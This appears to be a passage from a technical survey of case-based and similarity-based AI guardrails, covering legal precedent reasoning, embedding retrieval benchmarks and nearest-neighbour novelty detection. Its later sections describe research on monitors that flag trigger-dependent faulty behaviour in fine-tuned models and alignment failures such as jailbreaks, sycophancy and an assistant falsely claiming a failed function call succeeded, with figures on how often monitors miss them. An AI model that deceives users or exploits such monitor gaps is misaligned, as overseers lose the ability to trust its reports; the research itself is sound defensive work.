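- Retrieve the past case most similar to the new problem.
- Reuse its solution, adapting it where necessary.
- Revise the solution after testing it or asking an expert.
- Retain the result as a new case.

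The server agent might retrieve lesson B and reuse it by listing the services that read from the staging database. An engineer might then revise the list to include a nightly job that the agent missed, and the agent would retain the longer checklist. A guardrail that copies the verdict of the nearest past case only retrieves and reuses, so it has no revision step to catch a bad match.

The cycle assumes that similar problems have similar solutions, which is an informal version of the Lipschitz condition. Smyth and Keane challenged this assumption in *Adaptation-Guided Retrieval* (1998). Their system, Déjà Vu, designed plant-control software by reusing old programs. They argued that the program with the most similar specification could be hard to adapt, while a less similar one might need only changes that the system knew how to make. They therefore used the system's knowledge of possible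 adaptations to choose which program to retrieve.

For example, a stored deletion procedure might match the staging database in brand and size but rely on a backup tool that isn't installed there. A procedure for another brand could be more useful if the agent can translate its commands. The objection is strongest for plans and lessons, which a system can modify, whereas a bare "allow" or "block" leaves almost nothing to adapt.

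*Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?* (McConomy, Bond and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models choose better precedents when they must check the conditions of each one. The researchers gave three models a library of 87 causal risk patterns and ten written cases about AI in real estate. Each pattern lists enabling conditions; one about indirect discrimination, for instance, requires data that reflect past disparities and a model with no fairness constraints. An expert chose the five most applicable patterns for each case, and the researchers counted how many of them appeared in the model's top ten.

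With no imposed structure, Grok found 53% of the expert's choices. Asking it to think step by step raised this to 57%, and requiring it to mark every condition as present, partial or absent, with quoted evidence, raised it to 83%. GPT-4o did not improve with the same procedure, going from 50% to 45%, and DeepSeek R1 ran out of tokens before producing an answer. The lead author was the only expert, although he fixed his choices before seeing any output. All three models are now old, so although checking conditions can help a great deal, it needs testing with each new model.

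The retain step can also do harm. McConomy and colleagues mention a companion study in which an expert corrected the system over successive rounds. By the second round, the most common error was overcorrection, where the expert and the system each adjusted too far in response to the other.

### How a distinguishing factor defeats a close match

A court may decline to follow the past case that looks most like the new one if a lawyer can distinguish it, which means pointing to a difference that undermines the reason for following it. In the 1980s, Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO, a program that generated arguments of this kind about American trade secret law.

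HYPO compared disputes by facts that tend to favor one side. In a trade secret dispute, for example, a bribed employee helps the company that owned the secret, and earlier disclosure to outsiders hurts it. One past case was more on point than another if it shared all the same relevant facts with the new dispute, plus at least one more. HYPO then cited a favorable case, generated the opponent's reply, which distinguished that case or cited a counterexample, and generated a rebuttal. A successor, CATO, by Vincent Aleven and Ashley, arranged such factors in a hierarchy, which let it generate arguments about whether a difference between cases mattered.

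Later theorists, among them the philosopher John Horty, stated precisely when a precedent settles a new case. The basic rule is a fortiori, meaning that the new case is at least as strong as the old one. Let W be the factors that favored the winning side in the past case, and L those that favored the losing side. Let W′ and L′ be the factors favoring the same two sides in the new case. The old verdict binds if

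W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L.

The new case must contain every factor that helped the old case's winner, and any factor in it that helps the loser must also have been in the old case.

Here is the rule applied to the staging database, with two invented precedents.

| | Factors for allowing | Factors for blocking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past case 1 | test environment, recent backup, owner approves | holds customer records | Allow |
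| Past case 2 | test environment, recent backup, owner approves, maintenance window, senior engineer present | production reads from it | Block |
| New request | test environment, recent backup, owner approves | holds customer records, production reads from it | ? |

Past case 1 looks closer to the new case because the two share four of the five factors found in either, an overlap of 0.80. Past case 2 shares four of seven, or 0.57. Cosine similarity on lists of ones and zeros ranks them in the same order, at 0.89 and 0.73. A system that copied the verdict from the nearest case would allow the deletion.

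But past case 1 doesn't bind, because the new request includes a reason for blocking that was absent from that case. Past case 2 does bind, because its reason for blocking is present again and outweighed more reasons for allowing than the new request has. An ordinary similarity score penalizes every difference, whichever side it helps, so the missing maintenance window and the absent senior engineer lower the score even though they strengthen the argument for blocking.

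The rule depends on the quality of its list of factors. Someone must write the list, decide which side each factor favors, and detect the factors in a messy request. If nobody listed a danger, the rule can't use it to distinguish a new request from a past case. The rule also leaves many cases undecided. For example, if a standby copy could take over for production, that would be a new reason to allow the request, and past case 2 would no longer decide it. A cautious system could pass such requests to a person.

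### What comes to mind and what applies

People also find it hard to retrieve cases by structure. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a puzzle in which rays strong enough to destroy a tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor, but only about one person in ten thinks of it unaided.

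In one of the experiments, students first memorized three stories. In one story, a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads, because a large force would set off the mines on any one of them. When the experimenters hinted that a story might help, 92% of the students solved the puzzle, compared with 20% without the hint. Most of the students without a hint presumably could have used the story, but it didn't occur to them that it was relevant.

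Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus separated surface similarity from structural similarity in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (1993). Participants read a set of short stories, then returned about a week later to read new ones and write down any earlier story that came to mind. In one original story, a hawk gives feathers to a hunter whose arrows fly badly, and the grateful hunter promises not to shoot at her. The structural match is about two countries, one of which sells computers to its badly armed attacker in return for peace. The surface match still has a bird, a hunter and some feathers, but the hunter breaks his promise and kills the bird.

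In the second experiment, people recalled the original story 56% of the time when another story matched it in both characters and causal structure, 53% when only the characters matched, 12% when only the causal structure matched, and 9% when neither did. Matching characters therefore raised recall by 44 percentage points, and matching causal structure raised it by 3. But when the same people judged how soundly one story supported conclusions about the other, they rated matches in causal structure well above matches in characters.

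Forbus, Gentner and Law explained this in 1995 with a two-stage model called MAC/FAC. The first stage counts how often each kind of object and relation occurs in a description, and compares the counts with a dot product. The second stage aligns the causal structure of the few best candidates. The quick first stage can drop a good analogy, just as embedding search can before a reranker runs.

People sometimes recall past cases by their underlying structure rather than their surface features. Laura Novick found in 1988 that students with more mathematical expertise were better at retrieving problems with the same underlying structure. Kevin Dunbar's studies of scientists and of political argument found that people who make up their own analogies often choose ones with little surface likeness. Experiments that test memory for stories read once in a laboratory may therefore underestimate how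 well people recall structurally similar cases in a field they know.

These experiments give a designer a reason to choose the key carefully, although they don't predict how a particular encoder will rank cases. In a 1983 study, Gick and Holyoak found that students who compared two analogous stories and described what they had in common were more likely to transfer the solution to a new problem. A developer could similarly index lesson B under "someone removed a resource without checking what depended on it" rather than under the words of the original ticket.

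### Proposals to guide AI by precedent

General rules leave room for interpretation, so some researchers have proposed using past decisions to guide AI systems. Chen and Zhang tested this in *Case Law Grounding* (2025, first version 2023) on decisions where the right answer depends on a community's norms. One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to predict how toxic people with different experiences of online abuse would rate a post, from 1 to 5.

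For each new item, the system used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to retrieve the 15 past cases with the highest cosine similarity. A person or GPT-4 Turbo then marked each case as an applicable precedent or not. The decision was the most common verdict among the precedents, with ties settled by the verdict of the most similar case. For comparison, the person or model also made decisions from written guidelines instead. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with guidelines.

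| Group | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These are large gains, but the human samples were small. Participants judged batches of ten items, and the r/Coronavirus result for people comes from a single batch. The measure of accuracy also favors precedents, because the correct answers were the moderators' own decisions or the group's average rating, and the precedents came from the same source. The experiment therefore shows that cases convey a community's habits better than its published rules do, but not whether those habits are good, which matters more when a past verdict concerns safety.

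Participants also gave their own final decision after reviewing the cases. In four of the five groups, these decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions from rules, and Chen and Zhang conclude that precedents should be binding. However, they compared binding and non-binding precedents each with rules rather than directly with each other, and r/AmItheAsshole showed the opposite pattern. In that group, participants who were free to depart from the precedents did 20 points better than those with rules.

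The similarity metric had more influence than one would expect from the selection step. When the system retrieved very few cases, even a perfect judge would sometimes fail because none of them had the right verdict. If the judge rejected all 15 cases as inapplicable, the system treated them as tied and used the verdict of the nearest one, so the metric determined the outcome. Chen and Zhang used one encoder throughout, so their results don't show whether another metric would have done better.

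GPT-4 Turbo's instructions had Goodman's problem. They defined a relevant past decision as one where the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment", without specifying in which respects the comments had to be similar.

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed asking experts which facts an appropriate answer depends on. They started from 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI system and held six workshops with 20 legal experts. For a question from a mobile game company that sells user data, the experts said that an appropriate answer depends on where the company operates, whether minors play, what data it collects, what its terms of service say and what its advertisers collect. GPT-4 then wrote variants of the question that changed one of these facts at a time. Finally, they proposed having members of the public rate possible AI responses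 to each variant for appropriateness and harm.

In one set of three variants, the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or collect it and share it with the company. The texts are otherwise close paraphrases, so an encoder could easily score them as near-duplicates even though the legal advice should differ. Such sets would make good tests of a similarity metric. Feng, Chen and colleagues describe how to build the library but don't test whether an AI system behaves better with it.

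*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends reasoning by analogy but accepts that it requires "a theory of relevant similarities and differences". Analogy can't supply that theory by itself. Sunstein answers that people can often agree on the result of a particular case, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. These agreements then constrain later decisions.

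Almost any two cases can look alike if they are compared in a badly chosen respect. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared it to compulsory vaccination. Sunstein argues that Holmes was really reasoning from a very general idea of public welfare and never tested it against narrower principles that could also explain the earlier cases.

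Caputo also describes the opposite difficulty, which comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that contrary acts can express the same value. Some people show piety by covering their heads during prayer and others by uncovering them. Readers can't tell from a list of examples what unites the two unless they already understand the value behind them.

Caputo's main objection to Case Repositories is that experts choose the dimensions. If they think of age, the library will contain many variations in age and perhaps none in something that matters to people who weren't in the room. He suggests that the public should deliberate about which analogies are good ones, and that a language model should generate variations without direction from experts. (Caputo discloses that he later began working with the researchers behind both proposals.)

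Public deliberation would make the choice more accountable, though it would be slow for a library that changes every day. Leaving the variations to a model is less convincing, because its training would determine which facts it varied and which it left alone, and that choice would be harder to inspect. Expert dimensions are at least written down, so anyone can point out what is missing.

The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of dimensions. Chen and Zhang drew their precedents at random from past decisions, so any bias in those decisions would also enter the library. In law, appeals courts can reverse a decision, and legislatures can overrule a line of cases. An AI system's case library needs a similar way to remove bad precedents, or the metric will keep retrieving them.

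### Word matching against embeddings in legal search

Legal search lets researchers compare similarity metrics on real precedents, because judges record which earlier passages they relied on. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (Mori, Yih and colleagues, 2025) used decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union, which cites individual paragraphs. Each query was a paragraph from 2019 to 2021, and each method had to find the older paragraphs cited in it among more than 76,000 candidates.

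The table gives the share of cited paragraphs found in the top 1, 5 and 20 results. BM25 is the keyword method that did well on the LIMIT test.

| Method | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.4% |
| MiniLM, as released | 31.4% | 52.1% | 64.9% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 33.6% | 58.7% | 74.3% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 37.3% | 61.3% | 75.5% |
| MiniLM, trained on the court's citations | 41.8% | 67.3% | 79.4% |
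| LegalBERT, trained on the court's citations | 42.0% | 68.6% | 81.8% |

Keyword search beat every off-the-shelf encoder at finding the right paragraph within the top 5 or 20 results. Those encoders included the one used in Case Law Grounding and MiniLM, the default in NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit. OpenAI's newer, larger encoder did worse than its older one, so a general upgrade doesn't guarantee better retrieval of precedents.

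Training on citations helped most. Mori and colleagues trained MiniLM on just the oldest tenth of the data, from 1978 to 2000, and its top-5 result on decisions written about two decades later rose from 52.1% to 64.2%. Training on eight times as much data added only three more points. For a safety library, this suggests that a modest number of pairs showing which past case governed a decision could help more than a larger encoder.

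The test favors word matching, as Mori and colleagues acknowledge. This court often quotes or closely paraphrases the paragraphs it cites, while a lawyer with a new problem rarely has the right quotation to search with. They also argue that BM25 has an advantage when there is less quotation. Their evidence is that passages found only by BM25 shared fewer phrases with the query than passages found by both BM25 and ada-002. But this comparison leaves out passages found only by ada-002, which might share even fewer.

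In one failure, the query paragraph discussed both inhuman treatment and the EU's rules on arrest warrants. Its citation concerned the warrant rules, but four of ada-002's top five results were about inhuman treatment. A single embedding has to represent the whole paragraph, so a prominent topic can outweigh the relevant one. The same problem can affect long requests of any kind.

Word matching can do badly when two problems share their reasoning but not their vocabulary. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models worked examples from one reasoning test before questions from another. Without examples, Gemma 3 4B answered about 56% of the questions in a logical deduction test correctly. With examples from a different logic test, its score fell to 37% when BM25 chose them by matching words and rose to 58% when embeddings chose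 them. The larger Gemma 3 27B improved from 78% to 84% with BM25 and 88% with embeddings. Poorly chosen examples hurt the smaller model more, though embeddings didn't beat BM25 on every pair of tests.

A high embedding score can come from repeated wording. *What the Scores Miss* (2026) describes a drafting tool that searches about 4,000 British judgments for sentences similar to what a judge is writing. The developers tested four versions on eight texts, with ten suggestions each. They graded every suggestion for legal analogy, and a legal expert made corrections. Suggestions with a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more often repeated the input almost word for word, and many of the highest-scoring ones received low grades for analogy.

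The sample is small, but ranking the four versions by average cosine gave the same order as the expert's ranking, except that the top two were swapped. Within each list, however, the top suggestions were often copies of the same sentence. A judge can mistake several copies of one famous sentence for several courts reaching the same view independently. A guardrail that takes a vote among its nearest neighbours has a similar problem, because it would count five stored copies of one decision as five votes.

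## Benchmark tests of nearest-neighbour novelty detection

A novelty detector should stop a system from copying the closest match when its library contains no suitable past case. Researchers have tested these detectors mostly on images, usually by training a classifier on one set of photographs and checking whether the detector flags photographs from another.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun and colleagues built their alarm on an ordinary image classifier, using embeddings from the second-to-last layer, just before the class scores. The alarm scales these embeddings to length 1 and flags a new image if r, the Euclidean distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, exceeds a cutoff that lets 95% of familiar images pass. Setting the cutoff this way requires no examples of unfamiliar images, which is an advantage for safety, where nobody has examples of dangers that haven't happened yet.

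The distance r shows how crowded the space is around the new image. If the vectors have m dimensions and the library holds n of them, the density of familiar data near the image is roughly

k / (n × c × r^(m−1)),

where c is a constant. A large r therefore means that familiar images are rare there. Sun and colleagues proved that a cutoff on r makes the same decisions as the best possible classifier would if the density estimates were correct. They had to assume that OOD images are equally likely to land anywhere that familiar images are rare. The proof doesn't cover OOD images that land among the familiar ones, and most of the later criticism is about those.

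### Mahalanobis distance

The main rival is older and summarizes the library instead of searching it. It computes the average vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary around their class averages in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance from a new vector z to the nearest class is

min over c of √( (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) ).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each difference relative to the normal variation in that direction. Suppose familiar vectors have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 0.5 along another. An input 3 units from the average along the first axis has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, while an input 1.5 units away along the second has a distance of 3. Euclidean distance would rank the first input as more unusual.

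*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses this formula in a guardrail for language models, with only two classes, safe and unsafe prompts. A prompt far from both class averages counts as unfamiliar.

The formula suits data in which each class forms a Gaussian cloud, dense in the middle and thinner towards the edges, with the same shape for every class. If a class forms two separate clusters, its average falls in the gap between them. An input in the gap looks typical even though nothing in the library resembles it, whereas a k-NN search would find no close neighbours. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on their classifier's vectors and found that the classes were not Gaussian.

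The Gaussian summary is much smaller, though. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) points out that a k-NN alarm must keep an index of stored vectors and update it whenever the reference data change.

### The original results

Sun and colleagues first tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They used 50,000 training images and k = 50, and took OOD images from five other collections. The table gives FPR95, the percentage of OOD images that each method missed. Both methods used the same network within each pair of columns.

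| OOD images | Mahalanobis | k-NN | Mahalanobis, contrastive training | k-NN, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street numbers | 9.24 | 27.97 | 1.51 | 2.42 |
| Cropped LSUN scenes | 67.73 | 18.50 | 6.09 | 1.78 |
| iSUN scenes | 6.02 | 24.68 | 33.60 | 20.06 |
| Textures | 23.21 | 26.74 | 12.98 | 8.09 |
| Places | 83.50 | 47.84 | 28.41 | 23.02 |
| Average | 37.94 | 29.15 | 16.52 | 11.07 |

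On the ordinary network, k-NN had the better average, but Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five collections. Very bad results on LSUN and Places worsened its average. Without those two, Mahalanobis distance would average 12.8% and k-NN 26.5%, so the ranking depends on which collections the researchers chose as novel data. A designer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect may still prefer k-NN, because its worst result is much less bad.

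Contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together, improved both averages by more than switching between the two distances did. Longer training may explain some of the improvement, since the contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary one for 100. On iSUN, Mahalanobis distance did worse with the contrastive network, missing 34% of OOD images instead of 6%.

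The gap between the methods was larger on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. With contrastive training, k-NN missed 38% of OOD images and Mahalanobis distance missed 63%. When Sun and colleagues kept only a random 1% of the ImageNet training images in the library and reduced k to match, k-NN missed 39%. A small library can evidently work well if it covers the familiar data evenly. Safety lessons are unlikely to be spread that evenly, because people tend to write them after something goes wrong.

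Dividing each vector by its length takes one line of code, but without it the k-NN detector missed about 99% of the out-of-distribution images on ImageNet. Classifiers tend to produce longer vectors for familiar images than for strange ones, so two familiar images can be far apart because both vectors are long, while a strange image with a short vector is closer to everything. A developer who tested only on familiar images would not have noticed the problem, because the cutoff accepts 95% of them either way.

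The encoder matters at least as much. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) searched for unexpected objects in driving scenes, such as animals on the road. They scored each patch of an image by its average distance to the three nearest of 100,000 stored patches. On one benchmark, the false positive rate at 95% true positives was 54.7% with features from a convolutional network, ResNet50, and 19.8% with features from a small vision transformer. Vectors from inside the transformer's attention mechanism also worked considerably better than the outputs of the same blocks.

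### The "wrong questions" critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better encoder and a better distance can't solve the problem, although these results suggest that they eventually could. A feature distance measures whether an input produces unusual features in a particular network, not whether the input comes from a new distribution. Training a network only on familiar classes does not reward it for learning features that would reveal a new distribution.

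Their simplest demonstration tested a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks with images of dogs. The classifier hadn't been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. They didn't report k-NN for this test, but the same overlap would affect it, because if a dog's vector lies among the cats' vectors, its nearest neighbours are close too.

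To find out how often this happens, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and, for each set of OOD images, fitted a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell familiar features from OOD features. They trained it on labeled examples of both, which a real novelty detector never has, and tested it on new images. They reasoned that if even the oracle confuses the two groups, the network has discarded the information needed to separate them. They therefore counted the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC as error that no distance metric could remove.

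The oracle made substantial errors on the harder sets. Even for the largest model tested, a DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the error was above 5% on images chosen to resemble ImageNet without belonging to its classes.

Calling this error "irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle can draw only a flat boundary. k-NN and Mahalanobis distance can both draw curved ones, which might separate some features that the oracle confused. But the oracle had the large advantage of being given the correct answers, and it consistently outscored the best real detector.

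Even when the features contain the relevant difference, the distance can obscure it, because the difference may occupy only a few directions among hundreds and the others add noise. Li and colleagues used the OOD images to help find the best directions, keeping between 32 and 256 of those in which the combined data varied most. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one set of OOD images made detection worse on the others, so a designer can't choose the right directions without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

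Fitting the familiar data more accurately doesn't help novelty detection, and can even hurt it. Another test gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with an identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The model fit familiar images less and less well, yet detection improved at every step. The rescaling that distinguishes Mahalanobis distance from straight-line distance was making detection worse in that network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

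Li and colleagues tried to help a network detect unfamiliar objects by adding a class for "anything else". The network learned keyboards and porcupines as its known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A list of known dangers would probably have the same limit, protecting against dangers similar to those listed and little else.

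The critique shows that a detector's benchmark score is little help in predicting its performance on a kind of novelty that the benchmark left out. It doesn't show that feature distances are useless. They caught most OOD images in many of the tests above, and Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps.

### Domain feature collapse

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why novelty detectors built on classifiers for medical scans or satellite images can accept handwritten digits as familiar, even though the difference is obvious to people.

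Their theorem splits an input x into class features x_y, which determine its label y, and domain features x_d, which show what kind of image it is. A hospital's classifier of colon tissue sees only microscope images of colon tissue, so "this is a microscope image" is true of every training example. The network turns x into a vector z, and training is assumed to minimize

I(x; z) − β I(z; y).

I is mutual information, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalizes the network for the information z carries about the image, and the second rewards it for the information z carries about the label. When every training image comes from one domain, domain features carry no information about the label, so retaining them increases the penalty without increasing the reward. At the minimum, I(x_d; z) = 0, so the vector z carries no information about the domain.

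This depends on three strong assumptions: that all training data come from a single domain, that the domain features are independent of the class features, and that the network compresses its input as far as possible. Yang and colleagues accept that real networks rarely compress completely, and extend the argument to partial loss of information. Mutual information over the training images also doesn't determine how a network responds to images unlike any of them. The experiments infer the lost information from how poorly the alarms perform, rather than measuring it directly.

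Those experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Yang and colleagues used eleven single-domain collections, including tissue samples, satellite images, butterflies and playing cards. They held out a random third of the classes in each as unfamiliar inputs from the same domain. For inputs from outside the domain, they used other collections, such as digits, street numbers and chest X-rays. The table gives the average FPR95 for alarms built on DINOv2, either as pretrained or after fine-tuning on each collection's own classes.

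| Features and method | Unfamiliar classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, k-NN | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuned, k-NN | 61.9 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 62.5 | 18.5 |
| Two-stage, k-NN second | 65.2 | 3.2 |
| Two-stage, Mahalanobis second | 62.1 | 2.9 |

The first two rows compare the same kind of network with the same distance rule, before and after training on the task. After training, the alarm was better at detecting new classes within the domain, but it missed 25.4% of inputs from other domains, up from 0.9% before training. Neither set of features was good at detecting both kinds of input.

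The last two rows show the remedy, which uses each set of features for the job it does better:

1. Compute the new image's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour using the pretrained features. If it exceeds a cutoff that 99% of training images stay under, flag the image as coming from another domain.
2. Otherwise, pass the image to a second detector, which uses the fine-tuned features to look for unfamiliar classes.

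The first stage detected nearly all inputs from other domains. It can also compare domains that were probably rare in its training, such as colon tissue and chest X-rays, which it separated almost perfectly. The tradeoff is that at least 1% of familiar inputs will trigger a false alarm.

The first stage is also sensitive to outliers in the library. In a collection of rock photographs, a few outliers, including a marble countertop, raised the cutoff so much that the two-stage k-NN detector still missed 52.5% of inputs from other domains. Lowering the share of training images under the cutoff from 99% to 98% reduced the miss rate to 27.9%. Yang and colleagues left the rock collection out of their averages, so the figures in the table somewhat overstate the detector's performance.

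The left-hand column of results is more worrying for safety. Even the two-stage detectors missed more than 60% of unfamiliar classes within the domain, and the request to delete the staging database comes from the same domain as the agent's lessons. A domain filter could distinguish that request from a question about tax law, but it wouldn't help determine whether the deletion is safe.

### Which distance leads now

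Neither Mahalanobis distance nor k-NN has been better in every test. Yang and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance did better on a fine-tuned ResNet-50. It missed 16.2% of inputs from other domains and 59.9% of those from unfamiliar classes, while k-NN missed 25.8% and 64.4%. On a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with a contrastive loss, k-NN did slightly better on both. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), which compares the two with many other detectors, favors a multi-scale version of Mahalanobis distance. It also reports that CenterLoss, a training term that pulls each class toward its own center, makes detection worse. Sun and colleagues had attributed much of their success to compact classes, so compactness seems to help only up to a point.

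A developer should therefore compare both distances on the encoder the system will use, with unfamiliar inputs from inside and outside its domain.

### Unfamiliar inputs that cause no trouble

An alarm can also correctly detect that an input is new but misjudge the risk. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* tested this with the k-NN method on radar images of vehicles. The researchers trained classifiers on simulated images with heavy random noise, then tested them on clean simulated images and real ones. They set the alarm's cutoff to flag 1% of familiar data.

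Across four classifiers, the alarm flagged 48% to 92% of the clean simulated images, yet the classifiers labeled 91% to 99% of that set correctly. It flagged only 16% to 32% of the real images, where accuracy was lower (69% to 87%), so using the alarm to decide which set to trust would have led to the wrong choice.

The alarm was more informative within the set of real images. All four classifiers were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on the images it flagged. So a distance can help people decide which inputs to check first, even when it can't show whether a system is fit for a new environment.

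In a guardrail, the same mismatch would cause false refusals. An unusual phrasing, a different language or a new software version can be far from every past case and still be safe.

### From images to safety lessons

Image benchmarks can only show whether a detector flags inputs from outside the known classes. They can't test whether the nearest past case supplies the right lesson, because their past cases have only class labels. Still, the mechanisms behind the failures aren't specific to images. Suppose a company trains an encoder to route server tickets to the right team. A ticket about deleting a database goes to the database team whether the database is a scratch copy or in production, so training does little to make the encoder retain the difference. A request involving production could then land among harmless test requests, as the dogs landed among the cats.

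General text encoders train on much broader data, so this collapse should be less severe for them. Their distances may still not reflect danger, though, and the test results on text are not encouraging.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treated safe prompts as familiar and harmful ones as out-of-distribution. It used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small general-purpose encoder, to embed a library of about 40,000 prompts, mostly ordinary instructions. On six collections of toxic comments and hate speech, the k-NN distance reached an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.84. Hateful comments don't read like instructions to an assistant, so a distance can distinguish them by their style.

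Harmful requests do read like instructions, and the results were much worse:

| Harmful requests | k-NN AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| HarmBench | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| XSTest | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| AdvBench | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails | 0.22 | 0.25 |

A score below 0.5 means that harmful requests tended to be closer to the safe library than other safe prompts were. Contamination of the library may be part of the reason. An appendix lists hh-rlhf among the sources of safe prompts, and that dataset includes conversations in which people tried to draw out harmful answers. But contamination is unlikely to explain all six results, since short, plainly worded requests are typical of both harmful and safe prompts.

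Ganguly and colleagues propose a more elaborate method, T3, which combines three encoders and four measurements of how a prompt's neighbourhood overlaps with the library. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 or more on AdvBench but only 0.58 to 0.73 on XSTest and BeaverTails. To catch 95% of the harmful requests across all six collections, it had to flag between 16% and 88% of safe prompts. (A passage in the appendix puts this at 1–5%, which contradicts their own results.)

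Two of T3's four measurements also depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so a prompt's score changes from batch to batch. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two measurements in a separate test, the false alarm rate rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. A live system receives safe and harmful prompts mixed together, so it could perform better or worse than it did on the benchmark.

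### Alarms on a model's own activity

An alarm can also monitor a language model's internal activations for signs of abnormal behaviour. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models to answer questions properly when the prompt contained names from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained names from another, such as Bob. The detectors' training data contained only easy questions with names from the first group. The test was to pick out the shortcut answers on harder questions with new names.

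In an earlier version of the task, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every abnormal one used Bob. With more names, a Mahalanobis detector did no better on any task except modular addition, and on many it did much worse. Johnston and colleagues take this as support for their suspicion that the names had revealed which prompts were abnormal. The detector had apparently been responding to surface similarity, so its earlier scores overstated how well it recognized faulty reasoning.

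No detector worked across all models and tasks. Changing the distance made little difference. Results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours, so the same tasks were hard for both.

Teams of AI agents are harder still. In *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent systems, k-NN beat random scoring on two of four measures, but its AUROC was not significantly better than random (p = 0.63). The local outlier factor showed no sign of beating random scoring on any of the four measures. Four Gemma 4 language models, given no examples, beat random scoring on all four.

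The most encouraging result comes from using a distance as a novelty alarm alongside a trained safety classifier. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models on conversations labeled safe or unsafe, and deliberately left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme sycophancy and lying about the results of a function call. In the training data, function calls always succeeded and were always labeled "safe". When a call failed in testing and the assistant claimed it had worked, a guard model could therefore pass the conversation, but the novelty alarm could react to the unfamiliar error message.

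At a low false alarm rate on familiar safe conversations, the guard model alone caught 39% of the new failures on average. Adding Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text raised this to 45%. Feng and colleagues gained less from using a guard model 20 times larger. A distance-based alarm is therefore worth having as a second check, although the combined monitor still missed more than half of the failures.

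They also built a test set of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, to measure how often the alarm flags conversations only because they are unfamiliar. To fix these false alarms, they suggest adding the harmless conversations to the training data. With a k-NN alarm, however, once the library contains enough harmless Swahili conversations, harmful ones in Swahili also have close neighbours, and the alarm stops flagging them for their language.

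## Experiments with guardrails that retrieve past decisions

Unlike novelty alarms, the guardrails in this section use the verdicts stored with past cases. Most show a few retrieved cases to a language model, which decides whether to allow the new request.

Designers build guardrails this way mainly so they can correct them without retraining. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderation system from Meta in which a case added to the library takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining would take days to weeks. One model can also serve several products, each with its own library.

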